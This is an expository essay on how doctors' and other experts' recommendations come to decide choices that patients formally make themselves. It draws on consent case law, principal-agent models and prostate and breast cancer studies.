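# How expert recommendations dominate nominally shared decisions

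## Who is supposed to decide: consent, advice and shared decisions

Many important decisions involve a lay party, who has the right to decide, and an expert, who knows more about the subject. A patient may refuse an operation, a client may turn down a settlement, and a saver may ignore an adviser's plan. Economists call the recognised right to make or refuse a decision formal authority, and effective control over what happens real authority. One person can have formal authority while another has real authority. Researchers have studied this mostly in medicine, where the right to decide is clear and doctors routinely give recommendations.

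In an ordinary case, a man of 67 learns that he has early prostate cancer, small and apparently slow-growing. He has three reasonable options: surgery to remove the prostate, radiotherapy, or active surveillance, which means regular blood tests, scans and repeat biopsies, with treatment only if the cancer starts to grow. Surgery and radiotherapy lower the chance that the cancer spreads, but either can leave him with lasting urinary, sexual or bowel problems. Surveillance spares him those problems for as long as it lasts, but he lives with an untreated cancer. The urologist explains all this in a quarter of an hour and recommends surgery. The man asks how long he will be in hospital and signs the consent form.

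His consent was properly documented, and he could have refused. It is harder to say whether he decided anything, because his signature shows only that he agreed.

### How the right came to the patient

Doctors have long needed a patient's agreement before operating; without it, an operation could count as battery. In the twentieth century, patients also had to be told more before they agreed. Informed consent is the requirement that a competent patient hear the material facts and agree before treatment. Courts developed much of it in lawsuits over what doctors had not told their patients.

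The best-known American ruling is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Jerry Canterbury was a nineteen-year-old typist at the FBI with severe pain between his shoulder blades. In 1959 a neurosurgeon, William Spence, told him that he would need a laminectomy, the removal of the back part of a vertebra. Canterbury did not object or ask what the operation involved. His mother asked by telephone whether it was serious, and Spence replied "not anymore than any other operation." She reached Washington after the surgery and signed a consent form then. The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. He still needed crutches at the trial nine years later. Spence testified that paralysis could follow about one percent of laminectomies, and that telling patients so was bad practice because it might put them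 off surgery they needed.

The trial judge threw the case out, but the appeals court sent it back for a new trial. The judges reasoned that patients can usually look only to their own doctor for information, and that their dependence on him is "well-nigh abject". The doctor therefore has a duty to explain the options and their dangers, and choosing among them is "the prerogative of the patient, not the physician". Most American courts at the time let the custom of the profession determine what a doctor had to disclose. The Washington judges rejected that standard because it would have let doctors alone decide what to tell patients.

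British law formally left disclosure to medical opinion for much longer, although English judges had quietly stopped applying the rule before the UK Supreme Court abolished it in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9 to 10 percent chance of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders stick during birth. She had told her obstetrician, Dr McLellan, more than once that she was anxious about a vaginal delivery. McLellan did not mention the risk. Her policy was not to, because she thought most women who heard of it would ask for a caesarean and that this was against their interests. Complications during the delivery left Montgomery's son with cerebral palsy, as Dorotheou's *Case Comment* (2015) recounts.

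Under the Montgomery test, a doctor must take reasonable care to disclose material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. Whether a risk is material cannot be decided by its percentage alone. The judges cited an Australian case about a risk of blindness in one eye, which mattered more because the patient was already blind in the other. Doctors need not disclose risks in an emergency, when patients make clear that they would rather not discuss them, or when disclosure would seriously damage the patient's health. But a doctor does not fulfil the duty to a patient by "routinely demanding her signature on a consent form". The court also quoted with approval guidance from the General Medical Council, the doctors' regulator, that doctors may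 recommend an option but "must not put pressure on the patient to accept their advice".

Montgomery's claim also depended on what she would have chosen had she known of the risk. The trial judge had found that she would have gone ahead with the vaginal birth anyway. The UK Supreme Court disagreed, relying heavily on McLellan's own evidence. It asked what Montgomery would have chosen after a conversation in which nobody pressed her to accept the doctor's recommendation. The judges knew that this was hard to achieve in an ordinary consultation, writing that "few patients do not feel intimidated or inhibited to some degree."

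### What sharing adds to consent

Informed consent applies even when only one treatment makes sense, because the patient can still refuse it. Shared decision-making is meant for cases with at least two reasonable courses, where clinician and patient compare the options and choose in the light of what the patient values. The founding statement came from Charles, Gafni and Whelan (1997), in *Shared decision-making in the medical encounter*, who thought that people were promoting the idea faster than they were defining it. They had life-threatening illness in mind, with several treatments and a lot of uncertainty, and proposed four characteristics:

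- at least two people take part, the physician and the patient;
- both share information;
- both take steps to build a consensus about the preferred treatment;
- they reach an agreement on the treatment to implement.

Two years later, *What do we mean by partnership in making decisions about treatment?* (Charles, Whelan and Gafni, 1999) compared the shared model with two rivals. In the paternalistic model, the doctor picks a treatment and the patient goes along with it. In the informed model, the doctor supplies the facts and then has no further legitimate role, so the patient deliberates and decides alone. In the shared model, both say what they would prefer and why, and both agree on the decision. A paternalistic consultation and a shared one can therefore both end with the patient agreeing to the treatment the doctor favours, and nobody could tell from the medical record which kind had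 taken place.

Busy clinicians needed a model they could follow in the consulting room. Elwyn, Durand and colleagues (2017) revised an earlier one in *A three-talk model for shared decision making*, after consulting 19 specialists in the subject, 153 members of interested groups and 316 practising doctors. Only seven of the 153 described themselves as patients. The model has three steps, and the conversation can move back and forth between them. In team talk, the prostate patient's urologist would tell him that there is a choice to make, offer support in making it, and ask about his goals. In option talk, she would compare the alternatives, including their harms and benefits. In decision talk, she would ask what matters most to him, and they would reach a decision that reflects his informed preferences and draws on her experience.

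Team talk is easy to skip. *Shared decision-making in renal cell carcinoma* (Bresser, 2026) cites research in which only 45% of health professionals reported making it clear during the consultation that there was a decision to make. The urologist in the example did not make this clear either. She went straight to the options and then to her recommendation. Trained observers have scored many recorded consultations on steps much like these, so there is a good deal of evidence on what doctors do in practice.

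### Why knowing the outcomes does not settle the choice

The prostate decision is preference-sensitive because it has more than one medically reasonable option, and the best one depends on what the patient values. Wennberg (2005) used the term in *Variation in Use of Medicare Services Among Regions* for care whose trade-offs should rest on the patient's own values, and judged that the American system tended to misuse such care rather than provide too little of it.

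Some invented round numbers show where the expert's knowledge runs out. Suppose that surgery, compared with surveillance, lowers the chance that the cancer spreads by 5 percentage points and raises the chance of lasting incontinence by 15 points, and ignore everything else. Let *s* stand for how bad the man considers spread and *i* for how bad he considers incontinence. Surgery is better for him if 5*s* is greater than 15*i*, that is, if he thinks spread more than three times as bad as incontinence. For a man who thinks it only twice as bad, surveillance is better. The urologist supplies the 5 and the 15. She cannot get the ratio of *s* to *i* from any trial, because it is a fact about the man. (The division of labour isn't perfectly clean. A urologist who has followed hundreds of patients may know better than he does what living with incontinence is like.)

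So a doctor who recommends surgery has already put some value on that ratio, whether or not she asked him about it. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012) argues that besides the medical diagnosis, the doctor needs an accurate "preference diagnosis", since she cannot recommend the right treatment without understanding how the patient values the trade-offs, and that doctors often misdiagnose preferences. The Dartmouth Atlas, a project that maps medical practice across the United States, discusses surgery for breast cancer in *Preference-sensitive care*. A woman who keeps her breast may face radiation or chemotherapy and has to live with the risk that the cancer returns there, and her own opinion of those outcomes should govern the choice. Yet rates of these operations vary so much from place to place that local medical opinion seems to have a strong influence, though regional rates alone can't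 show what happened between any one woman and her surgeon.

### Four reasons for agreeing

Concordance is the share of cases in which the patient's choice matches the recommendation. If a urologist recommends surgery to a hundred men and ninety have it, concordance is 90 percent. That figure alone doesn't show how much power she has over their decisions, because men can come to agree with her in different ways.

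- **He would have chosen surgery anyway.** He could not stand the thought of leaving a tumour where it was, and had made up his mind before he sat down.
- **She fitted the advice to him.** She asked what worried him, learned that he had watched his brother die of the disease, and recommended surgery for that reason. Had he cared most about avoiding incontinence, she would have recommended surveillance.
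- **He knowingly delegated.** He understood that there were three options and that the choice was his, and he preferred to leave it to someone he trusted.
- **He gave way.** He leaned towards surveillance, or would have if anyone had asked, and did not feel able to say so.

The patient's right to decide clearly becomes meaningless only when he gives way to the doctor. If the urologist has fitted her advice to the man's values, they still shape the outcome, even if she proposes it. Bresser even writes that once doctor and patient have properly discussed the choice, the options and the patient's preferences, it does not matter which of them decides.

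Delegation is a harder case, because a person can exercise a right by handing it to somebody else. *The physician–patient encounter* treats this as a separate model, with the doctor as the patient's "perfect agent". Charles and colleagues accept that a patient and a doctor who both prefer the doctor to decide have formed a kind of partnership, but only if they have discussed other ways of deciding and explicitly agreed on this one. They add that such a discussion is unlikely with a doctor who has been paternalistic from the start. By that standard, the man who nods and asks about his hospital stay has not delegated the decision and may just have kept quiet about it.

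Patients can also give way to a doctor who is not domineering. *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship*, by Emanuel and Emanuel, describes a paternalistic relationship in which the physician presents selected information that encourages the patient to consent to what the physician thinks best. Montgomery was in roughly this position. She voiced her worries, but she did not know the fact that would have led her to request a caesarean.

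A researcher could try to tell these men apart by changing the recommendation and keeping everything else the same. The man who had already made up his mind will still have surgery. The others may all switch, including the one whose urologist usually fits her advice to him, because he has good reason to trust it. To detect fitted advice, the researcher would have to compare patients who value different things and see whether the doctor's recommendation changes with them. Delegating and giving way look the same to an observer, so separating them probably means asking the man, away from the doctor, what he wanted and whether he had meant to leave the decision to her. Even then the answer could be mixed, since he may trust his urologist, half prefer surveillance, and not want to make a fuss.

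### Should doctors recommend at all?

If patients give way so easily, one remedy is for doctors to keep their opinions to themselves. The physician David Eddy, whom Charles and colleagues quote as an advocate of the informed model, came close to this position. He held that the preferences that count are those of the people who will live or die with the outcomes. If Mrs Smith and Mrs Brown are both accurately informed and choose differently, both are correct, and "neither should be persuaded to change her mind". On this view, a recommendation from someone in authority is redundant at best and coercive at worst.

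In *Physician recommendations and patient autonomy* (1996), the American physicians Timothy Quill and Howard Brody replied to this way of thinking, which they called the "independent choice" model. They argued that it confuses autonomy with independence. A patient left alone with a list of options and odds is free of his doctor's influence, but she has also abandoned him when her experience would be most useful. Quill and Brody wanted doctors to say what they think, argue for it if the patient disagrees, and then respect the patient's choice. Ubel added in *What should I do, doc?* (2002) that recommendations can benefit patients psychologically.

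Most later guidance is closer to Quill and Brody's position, with conditions. The General Medical Council allows doctors to make recommendations but not to pressure patients. Elwyn and colleagues object only to recommendations that doctors make without considering what matters to the patient, and they think good shared decision-making removes the fear of abandonment.

Much of this disagreement is about facts. If patients treat a recommendation as one more piece of information and drop it when it doesn't suit them, a doctor who withholds it deprives them of something useful and protects them from very little. If patients tend to choose what the doctor recommends, even when they would otherwise have wanted something else, Eddy's worry applies however well-meaning the doctor is. The rule against pressure would then not be enough, because a patient who finds it hard to contradict a doctor can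 feel pressured by what the doctor meant only as advice.

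## When a formal right to decide becomes a formality

It is sometimes sensible to accept almost everything an expert proposes, so a person who does so isn't necessarily timid or lazy. The best-known explanation is Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which was written with companies in mind. Shareholders formally control the board of directors, but top executives may dominate the board, and they often approve whatever the company's divisions propose.

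### Why an uninformed person says yes

In the model, a principal has the right to decide, and an agent looks into the options and proposes one. They could be a chief executive and a division manager choosing a new project. There are at least three possible projects, and at first neither person can tell them apart. The principal's favourite would bring her a benefit *B*, and the agent's favourite would bring him a benefit *b*. Doing nothing brings each of them zero. For each of them, at least one project would be a disaster.

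The principal and the agent can each investigate, and each learns either what every project is worth or nothing. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. Each chooses how hard to look, and looking harder is more of a burden. The parameter α measures how well their interests match. In the simplest version, only two projects are worth considering, and α is the probability that both people prefer the same one. If they prefer different projects, the agent's favourite neither benefits nor harms the principal.

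Suppose the agent has found his favourite project and proposes it, while the principal has learned nothing. She could pick a project at random, but the risk of a disaster makes that worse than doing nothing, which gives her zero. Accepting the proposal gives her α*B* on average, which is more than zero, so she accepts. In Aghion and Tirole's words, she "optimally rubber-stamps" the proposal, so the agent has real authority even though she keeps formal authority.

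Her expected benefit is the sum of three cases:

- With probability *E* she knows the options and takes her favourite, worth *B*.
- With probability (1 − *E*)*e* only the agent knows them, and she accepts his proposal, worth α*B* on average.
- With probability (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*) neither knows anything and nothing happens.

That makes *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*, before subtracting the cost of her own investigation.

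If a principal is rarely informed (*E* = 0.1) and her agent is capable and fairly trustworthy (*e* = 0.9, α = 0.8), the agent's proposal decides 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, of cases. The principal still gets 0.1*B* + 0.81 × 0.8*B* = 0.748*B*, about three quarters of what she would get if she always knew her best option. With no agent, she would get 0.1*B*. If she stopped investigating and the agent carried on as before, she would get 0.72*B*, so her own investigating adds less than 3 percent of *B*. She would do much more of it only if it took very little effort.

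A principal who oversees many agents has less time for each proposal, so she is more likely to rubber-stamp it. She is also more likely to rubber-stamp an urgent proposal, because checking it delays the benefit. If α is high enough, she doesn't check at all.

People behaved much like this in a laboratory test of the model. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned it into a card game for 504 people, mostly students in Zurich. One face-down card paid the principal most, another paid the agent most, and the other 33 paid nothing. A face-up card offered both players a small safe sum. Players could pay for a better chance of seeing every card. Principals who had kept the right to choose but hadn't seen the cards followed the agent's recommendation 94.1 percent of the time. Those who had seen the cards always chose the one that paid them most.

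In some versions of the game, the principals would have earned more by handing the right to choose to the agent. They did so in only about 40 percent of those cases, partly, it seems, because they disliked being overruled. Principals who kept the right bought a better chance of seeing the cards than the model predicts, so they were not keeping it just to agree with the agent. They deferred when they failed to learn anything themselves.

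### When checking more makes things worse

In this model, the obvious remedy of having the principal check more can reduce the agent's effort. His research benefits him only when the principal is uninformed, because otherwise she takes her own favourite whatever he has found. An extra unit of *e* is therefore worth (1 − *E*)*b* to him. If *E* rises from 0.1 to 0.5, that value falls from 0.9*b* to 0.5*b*, and he works less.

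Suppose, as an invented example, that *e* falls by as much as the principal raises *E*. If she raises *E* from 0.1 to 0.3, *e* falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and her expected benefit drops from 0.748*B* to 0.692*B*, even before accounting for the effort of the extra checking. With these numbers, she would have to raise *E* above 0.65 to do better than she did at the start.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent is searching for something that neither party knows yet, and he searches less if he expects the principal to overrule him. With fraud, by contrast, everyone knows in advance that embezzlement is wrong, so a manager who expects more audits steals less.

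In *Monitoring your Friends, not your Foes* (2010), Dominguez-Martinez, Sloof and von Siemens tested this with 170 students in Amsterdam. A manager chose whether to pay 10 points to monitor a worker. The worker saw her choice, then decided whether to pay 10 points to find out what three projects were worth. In one version, the manager's favourite project gave the worker 15 points, while his own favourite gave him 100. In that version, workers gathered information 77 percent of the time when they were not monitored and 17 percent when they were. Most managers seem to have anticipated this, since they monitored in only 19 percent of cases.

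When the manager and worker favoured the same project, monitoring raised information gathering from 89 to 99 percent. Dominguez-Martinez and colleagues suggest that these workers saw monitoring as a sign of support. I would be cautious about that rise, since it was smaller and not statistically significant when the manager could not verify what the recommended project was worth. Monitoring seems to discourage people mainly when they expect to lose from it.

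### A full understanding of a single offer

Someone who understands the options perfectly can still approve a proposal far from what he wants if another person decides what to offer. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied local votes on public spending. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and voters can accept or reject it but cannot propose a different figure. If they reject it, they get whatever the law prescribes, which might be last year's budget or no money at all. Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the official wants as much spending as possible, perhaps out of sincere conviction, and that nobody is uncertain about anything.

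Suppose a voter wants a budget of 5 and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the budget will be 0 unless he approves a proposal, he will accept any single offer up to 10, because 10 is no further from what he wants than 0 is. An official who knows this can propose 10 and get it. The voter has then approved twice the spending he wanted, freely and with all the facts. If the fallback were 3, the most he would accept would be 7, and if it were 5, he would accept no increase.

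The proposer's power therefore grows as the fallback gets worse. In one of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the bridge, the more voters will approve to replace it, and if it is bad enough, they will approve a sum that every one of them thinks is too high. Romer and Rosenthal also found that most voters may be better off when the official can raise some tax without asking them. If every tax needs approval, voters who refuse may get no service at all, so refusing is very hard.

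A proposer can have even more power over a series of votes than over a single one. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, analysed a proposer who can make a series of offers, each adapted to what earlier votes have left in place. Under fairly broad conditions on preferences, she gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting point, even though the voters think ahead.

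Doctors often decide which options a patient hears about. If a urologist offers a man only surgery or leaving his cancer alone, refusing surgery looks dangerous. If she also mentions active surveillance, he can compare surgery with something much better than leaving the cancer alone. She may have no selfish motive for omitting surveillance and may simply think it inferior. She has less power than the superintendent, though, because the man can ask about other options or see another doctor. He is likely to do so only if he suspects that something is missing.

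### How patients differ from the principal

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the patient would be the principal and the doctor the agent. The model accounts for the doctor's greater knowledge of treatments, but not for her ignorance of the patient's values. It assumes that an agent who has researched the projects knows what each is worth to the principal as well as to himself. A urologist doesn't know how her patient weighs the spread of his cancer against incontinence unless he tells her, and he may not have thought about it before.

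This changes the meaning of α. Aghion and Tirole treat it as fixed and known, and it is below 1 because the agent has interests of his own. When a doctor has no such interests, α can still be below 1 because she has misjudged what the patient values, and she can raise it by asking him. The patient doesn't know α, so he has to judge how far to trust her advice, and he can't do that from her good intentions alone.

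The principal also chooses how informed to be, weighing the known effort of investigating against what she expects to gain, but patients don't make that choice. The man with prostate cancer gets fifteen minutes, and most of what he learns in that time depends on what the urologist chooses to explain. Nadine Montgomery made no such calculation about the risk of shoulder dystocia, because her obstetrician never mentioned it. Patients also usually end up with partial information, some of it probably wrong, whereas the principal learns everything or nothing.

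The case for rubber-stamping also depends on the agent's preferred option being no worse for the principal than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole note that if a plausible option could harm her, even an uninformed principal can use her authority by refusing to approve anything until the agent proves that his proposal isn't the harmful one. Surgery can leave people worse off than they would be without it, so a patient who can't choose between surgery and radiotherapy may still have good reason to demand evidence or a second opinion before agreeing to either.

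These experiments tested students playing for points, so they don't show whether a patient's questions make a doctor work less. I would guess the effect is small in medicine, where doctors have professional duties and usually want the patient to do well. The explanation of why an uninformed person accepts a recommendation applies better there. But it doesn't cover the man who wants surveillance and is afraid to say so, because it assumes the principal always does what she thinks is best for herself.

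### What an approval reveals

In the earlier worked example, the principal approves 98 percent of the agent's proposals. Out of 1,000 cases, the agent makes a proposal in 900. The principal knows the options in 90 of those and overrules him in 18, the fifth where their interests differ. She approves the other 882, but she would have turned down 162 of them had she known what they were worth to her.

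Another principal investigates every proposal successfully (*E* = 1), and her agent shares her preference 98 percent of the time. She agrees with every proposal she approves. Her approval rate is also 98 percent, the same as the first principal's, although the first principal examined only a tenth of the proposals.

The two principals differ in discrimination, which means how much more often someone accepts good proposals than bad ones. Both accept every good proposal, meaning one that matches their own favourite. The first also accepts 90 percent of bad proposals, while the second accepts none, so discrimination is 10 percentage points for the first and 100 for the second. In this model, discrimination equals *E*.

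Real reviewers also reject some good proposals by mistake. Suppose 80 percent of the proposals reaching reviewer A are good, and A approves 97 percent of the good ones and 80 percent of the bad ones. Reviewer B receives proposals that are 99 percent good, and approves 97 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. Under Bayes' rule, the share of approved proposals that are good equals the share of proposals received that are good, times the approval rate for good ones, divided by the overall approval rate. For A, that is 0.8 × 0.97 ÷ 0.936, or 82.9 percent.

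| Out of 1,000 proposals | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Good ones received | 800 | 990 |
| Good ones approved | 776 | 960 |
| Bad ones received | 200 | 10 |
| Bad ones approved | 160 | 1 |
| Approval rate | 93.6% | 96.1% |
| Good share among those approved | 82.9% | 99.9% |
| Discrimination | 17 points | 87 points |

A's review raises the good share only from 80 to 82.9 percent. Anyone who took a high approval rate as the sign of a rubber stamp would suspect B, even though B is far more careful than A.

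If A and B swapped workloads, A would approve 96.8 percent of B's proposals, close to B's own 96.1 percent. B's approval rate would drop to 79.6 percent on A's proposals, and 97.5 percent of those B approved would be good. When nearly all proposals are good, careful and careless reviewers look almost the same, because they differ mainly in how they treat the few bad ones.

The quality of the proposals can also depend on who reviews them. Aghion and Tirole warn that anyone who measures real authority by counting how often principals overrule agents must correct for self-censorship, since an agent may not propose his preferred option if he knows it will be rejected. Perhaps B receives so few bad proposals because people have learned not to send them. Similarly, a surgeon who knows that a patient dreads operations may never recommend one. The patient then agrees with everything the surgeon recommends,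 but has still had a large influence on those recommendations.

An approval rate alone cannot show whether anyone exercised judgment. A better test is how a person responds to bad or ill-fitting proposals, which is why experiments that give people contrary advice are so useful. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction for people advised by AI systems, between how often they follow a recommendation and how well they tell one situation from another.

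The same test works for preference-sensitive decisions. Suppose urologists recommend surgery to 100 men whose greatest fear is that their cancer will spread and to 100 whose greatest fear is incontinence. If 95 of the first group and 60 of the second agree, the men's values are affecting whether they have surgery. If 95 in each group agree, their values are making no difference at the point of consent, though some of the second group may have knowingly left the decision to their urologist.

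## How often patients end up with the treatment their doctor recommended

Scherr, Fagerlin and colleagues (2017) came close to running this comparison on real patients in *Physician Recommendations Trump Patient Preferences in Prostate Cancer Treatment Decisions*. They followed 257 men with early prostate cancer at four American veterans' hospitals. They asked the men what they wanted before they saw a urologist, recorded the consultations, and later checked the medical charts to see which treatment each man received. Most earlier researchers had questioned men afterwards, when they might have forgotten what they originally wanted.

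### Advice and preferences at the veterans' hospitals

Each man's tumour was graded 6 (low risk) or 7 (intermediate risk) on the Gleason scale, which is based on how the tumour looks under a microscope. Under American urology guidelines at the time, both surveillance and active treatment (surgery or radiotherapy) were reasonable options for such cancers. Before the consultation, the men received a decision aid, a booklet explaining the options. A research assistant then read out a list of treatments and asked each man which he thought he might have if he turned out to have cancer. The men also answered questions about how much sex mattered to them and how anxious they were about prostate cancer, since both could reasonably affect their choice.

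Scherr and colleagues knew which treatment 211 men eventually had. Urologists had recommended active treatment to 118 of them, and 97 had it. They had recommended surveillance to 37, and only 2 of those had active treatment. The other 56 heard equally strong advice for both, and 14 had active treatment. So 132 of the 155 men who heard a definite recommendation (85 percent) followed it.

The men's initial preferences had no detectable relation to the treatment they received. Researchers started with a statistical model that included age, tumour grade and hospital. Adding the men's preferences, interest in sex and anxiety did not improve its predictions of treatment, but adding the urologist's advice improved them a lot. The odds of having active treatment were about 6 times as high when the urologist recommended it as when the advice was neutral.

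The urologists seem to have based their advice mostly on the tumour grade and the man's age rather than on what he wanted, which makes the high concordance more troubling. They recommended active treatment to 87 percent of men with a Gleason score of 7 and 27 percent of men with a score of 6. They recommended it to 60 percent of the men who had initially preferred active treatment and 68 percent of those who had preferred surveillance. They recommended surveillance to only 2 of the 41 men who had initially preferred it.

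The recordings help explain why. Urologists asked about erections or sexual activity in 67 percent of appointments, but asked how important sex was to the man in only 12 percent, and discussed what it meant for his choice of treatment in 13 percent. Some men went against their urologist's advice, including a younger man with an intermediate-risk cancer who chose surveillance because he could "not afford to miss work right now".

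### Other explanations for the result

The biggest weakness is that the men stated their preferences before they knew they had cancer. A man might favour surveillance in the abstract, learn that his score is 7, and sensibly change his mind before the urologist recommends anything. Scherr and colleagues measured anxiety again after the diagnosis and got much the same results with the new anxiety scores, but they did not ask the men again which treatment they preferred.

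The estimates are also imprecise. After adjustment, the odds of receiving active treatment were 1.06 times as high for men who had initially preferred it as for men with no clear preference. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.39 to 2.91, so preferences could still have had a moderate effect that the sample was too small to detect.

Something the researchers did not measure could also have influenced both the advice and the choice. If a biopsy finds cancer in many of the tissue samples, the urologist may recommend surgery and the patient may want it as soon as he hears the result. Tumour grade clearly works partly in this way. Without adjustment, a recommendation for active treatment multiplies the odds of having it by about 14, compared with 6 after adjustment for grade and the other factors. Scherr and colleagues tried to address this problem by separately analysing what predicted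 the recommendations, which come before the choice. That analysis shows what the urologists were responding to, but researchers need experiments to find out what the same man would have done if he had heard different advice.

The hospitals were unusual too. Most of the 47 urologists were still in training, with an average age of 32, and more experienced doctors might have asked more about what the men wanted. Some urologists may have thought there was little choice to make. Guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres, did not list surveillance in 2012 for men with a Gleason score of 7 who could expect to live more than ten years.

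### Preferences measured after the diagnosis

The 250 men in *Identification of Preference "Phenotypes" in Men With Prostate Cancer* (Saigal and colleagues, 2024) already had a diagnosis when they stated their preferences, which avoided the problem of timing. They used software based on conjoint analysis, a market research method that estimates how much weight people give to each feature of a product or, here, a treatment. The men fell into three groups. One cared most about a quick recovery and least about living longer, another gave its concerns fairly equal weight, and the third worried least about recovery time and surgical complications.

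Although these differences should matter in a preference-sensitive decision, the groups did not differ detectably in the treatment they chose. Only the doctor's recommendation was associated with having active treatment. According to UCLA Health's *Study identifies unique treatment preference profiles in men with prostate cancer*, Saigal, who sits on the board of the company that makes the software, thought doctors might have considered preferences that the software could not measure. Three broad groups also summarize the preferences of 250 men only crudely, so the study could have missed some influence of individual values.

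The men were nevertheless very satisfied and reported little conflict over their decisions. Satisfaction scores are poor evidence that a patient made the decision himself, because he can be satisfied with a decision that his own values did not affect. These men may still have been right to be satisfied, since a good doctor had advised them and treated them well.

A larger survey found a bigger role for patients' own knowledge and goals. In *Determinants of Active Surveillance Uptake in a Diverse Population-Based Cohort of Men*, Xu, Bock and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,688 men with low-risk prostate cancer in Georgia and the Detroit area. The urologist's recommendation was again the strongest influence. After adjustment, men whose urologist recommended surveillance were 6.59 times as likely to choose it. But men who knew more about prostate cancer also chose surveillance more often, and men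 who strongly wanted a cure or a longer life chose it less often. The men answered after choosing their treatment, so some may have adjusted their reasons to fit it.

Men who decide for themselves do not necessarily decide well. According to Healio's *Urologists' advice factors heavily in choosing active surveillance for prostate cancer* (2024), men who said they had made the decision themselves were more likely to choose surgery or radiotherapy. Many of them expected treatment to lengthen their lives, and about a third of the men who chose treatment thought their low-risk cancer was "serious" or "very serious". Xu thought the evidence supported neither belief. A urologist who talks such a man out of surgery strongly influences his decision, but may also bring it closer to what he would want if he understood his condition.

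Doctors' advice has changed since the men in Scherr's study saw their doctors, between 2008 and 2012. Of those men, some of whom had intermediate-risk cancer, 46 percent had surveillance. In the more recent *Patient and Context Factors in the Adoption of Active Surveillance*, 82 percent of 852 men with low-risk cancer chose it. The two groups aren't directly comparable, and better evidence about surveillance has persuaded patients as well as doctors. Still, I doubt that men's feelings about incontinence have changed nearly as much as urologists' opinions of surveillance.

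### Trust and delegation

Patients seem to follow advice more often when they get on well with their doctor. Orom, Underwood and colleagues (2016), in *Relationships as Medicine*, studied 1,166 men with prostate cancer that had not spread. Men who reported a better relationship with their doctor had nearly three times the odds of choosing the recommended treatment. Among men with low-risk cancer, the quality of the relationship mattered more when the doctor recommended more aggressive treatment. Orom and colleagues therefore warn that better relationships could lead to more overtreatment unless doctors also stop recommending treatments that don't help.

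Few prostate cancer patients say they want to hand the decision over completely, so these men's trust may not mean they were knowingly delegating it. Ihrig, Maatouk and colleagues (2020), in *The Treatment Decision-making Preferences of Patients with Prostate Cancer Should Be Recorded*, pooled four surveys of 7,169 men. They found that 5.5 percent preferred a passive role, 62.2 percent wanted to decide with the doctor, and 32.4 percent wanted an active role.

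*A Survey Study of Patient‐Physician Communication and Treatment Decision‐Making Preference* covers people newly diagnosed with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The largest group, 44.5 percent, preferred to decide jointly with their doctor, but the most common arrangement in practice was to leave every treatment decision to the doctor, as 33.2 percent did. Some of them may have been happy to do so once treatment began, but delegation probably doesn't explain all of the agreement between what doctors recommend and what patients end up with.

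### Surgeons' advice on removing a healthy breast

Some women with cancer in one breast also have the healthy one removed. Most of them have a low risk of a new cancer there, and there is no compelling evidence that the extra operation helps them live longer. Jagsi, Hawley and colleagues (2017), in *Contralateral Prophylactic Mastectomy Decisions in a Population-Based Sample of Patients*, surveyed 2,402 women in Georgia and Los Angeles County, typically about six months after diagnosis. The table compares their answers with the results from the veterans' hospitals. For the men, advice against active treatment means that the doctor recommended surveillance.

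| Doctor's advice | Men who had active treatment | Women who had the healthy breast removed |
|---|---|---|
| For it | 82% | 58.9% |
| Neutral or none | 25% | 20.9% |
| Against it | 5% | 2.1% |

Of the women who remembered a definite recommendation, about 88 percent followed it. That figure probably overstates the surgeons' influence, because most women in the survey kept the healthy breast anyway. Comparing the rows of the table is more useful. The share having the procedure was 57 percentage points higher among women advised to have it than among women advised against it. Among the men, the difference was 77 points.

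Women whose surgeon advised against removing the healthy breast almost never had it removed, while about four in ten declined the operation when their surgeon favoured it. One likely reason is that a woman can refuse an operation on her own but needs a willing surgeon to have one. Few women seem to change surgeons because the first advised against the operation. The ASCO Post reports that Steven Katz, who also worked on the survey, and his colleagues found that about 8 percent of women had their surgery from a second surgeon, whether or not the first had given that advice.

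These women reported from memory, and some may have forgotten advice they didn't follow. Jagsi and colleagues also suggest that surgeons may have kept quiet when a woman had clearly made up her mind. If so, some of the gap between the second and third rows comes from the women's influence on the surgeons.

Among women without a high genetic risk, 19 percent of those whose surgeons made no recommendation had the healthy breast removed, compared with 1.9 percent of those whose surgeons advised against it. Only 38 percent of the women who considered the operation knew that it does not improve survival for all women with breast cancer. Almost all who had it named peace of mind as an important reason, which could be a sound reason for a woman who knew the facts. But a surgeon who withholds an opinion to respect a patient's autonomy may leave her to decide based on a mistaken belief about what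 the operation can do.

### How often patients refuse cancer surgery

Outright refusal can be very rare. Andreasen, Knøfler and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Surgery Refusal in Patients with Colorectal Liver Metastases*, studied people whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver. At a large Copenhagen hospital, 1,478 patients were fit enough for surgery and had tumours that surgeons could remove. Only 21 of them (1.4 percent) refused the operation. Some did not want another operation, some preferred chemotherapy, and others thought they were too unfit or had practical reasons.

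The 1.4 percent refusal rate is weak evidence about whether the other patients deferred to their surgeons, because surgery was their only chance of a cure. Five years later, 36 percent of a comparison group who accepted surgery were alive, against 19 percent of those who refused. The refusers may have been sicker to begin with, which could explain part of the difference. The same refusal rate would be much more worrying for a preference-sensitive decision, such as surgery for low-risk prostate cancer.

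There is no standard refusal rate to compare it with. According to *Exploring behavioural motivations of treatment refusal in cancer* (2025), some researchers count only people who reject all conventional treatment, while others also count those who reject part of it.

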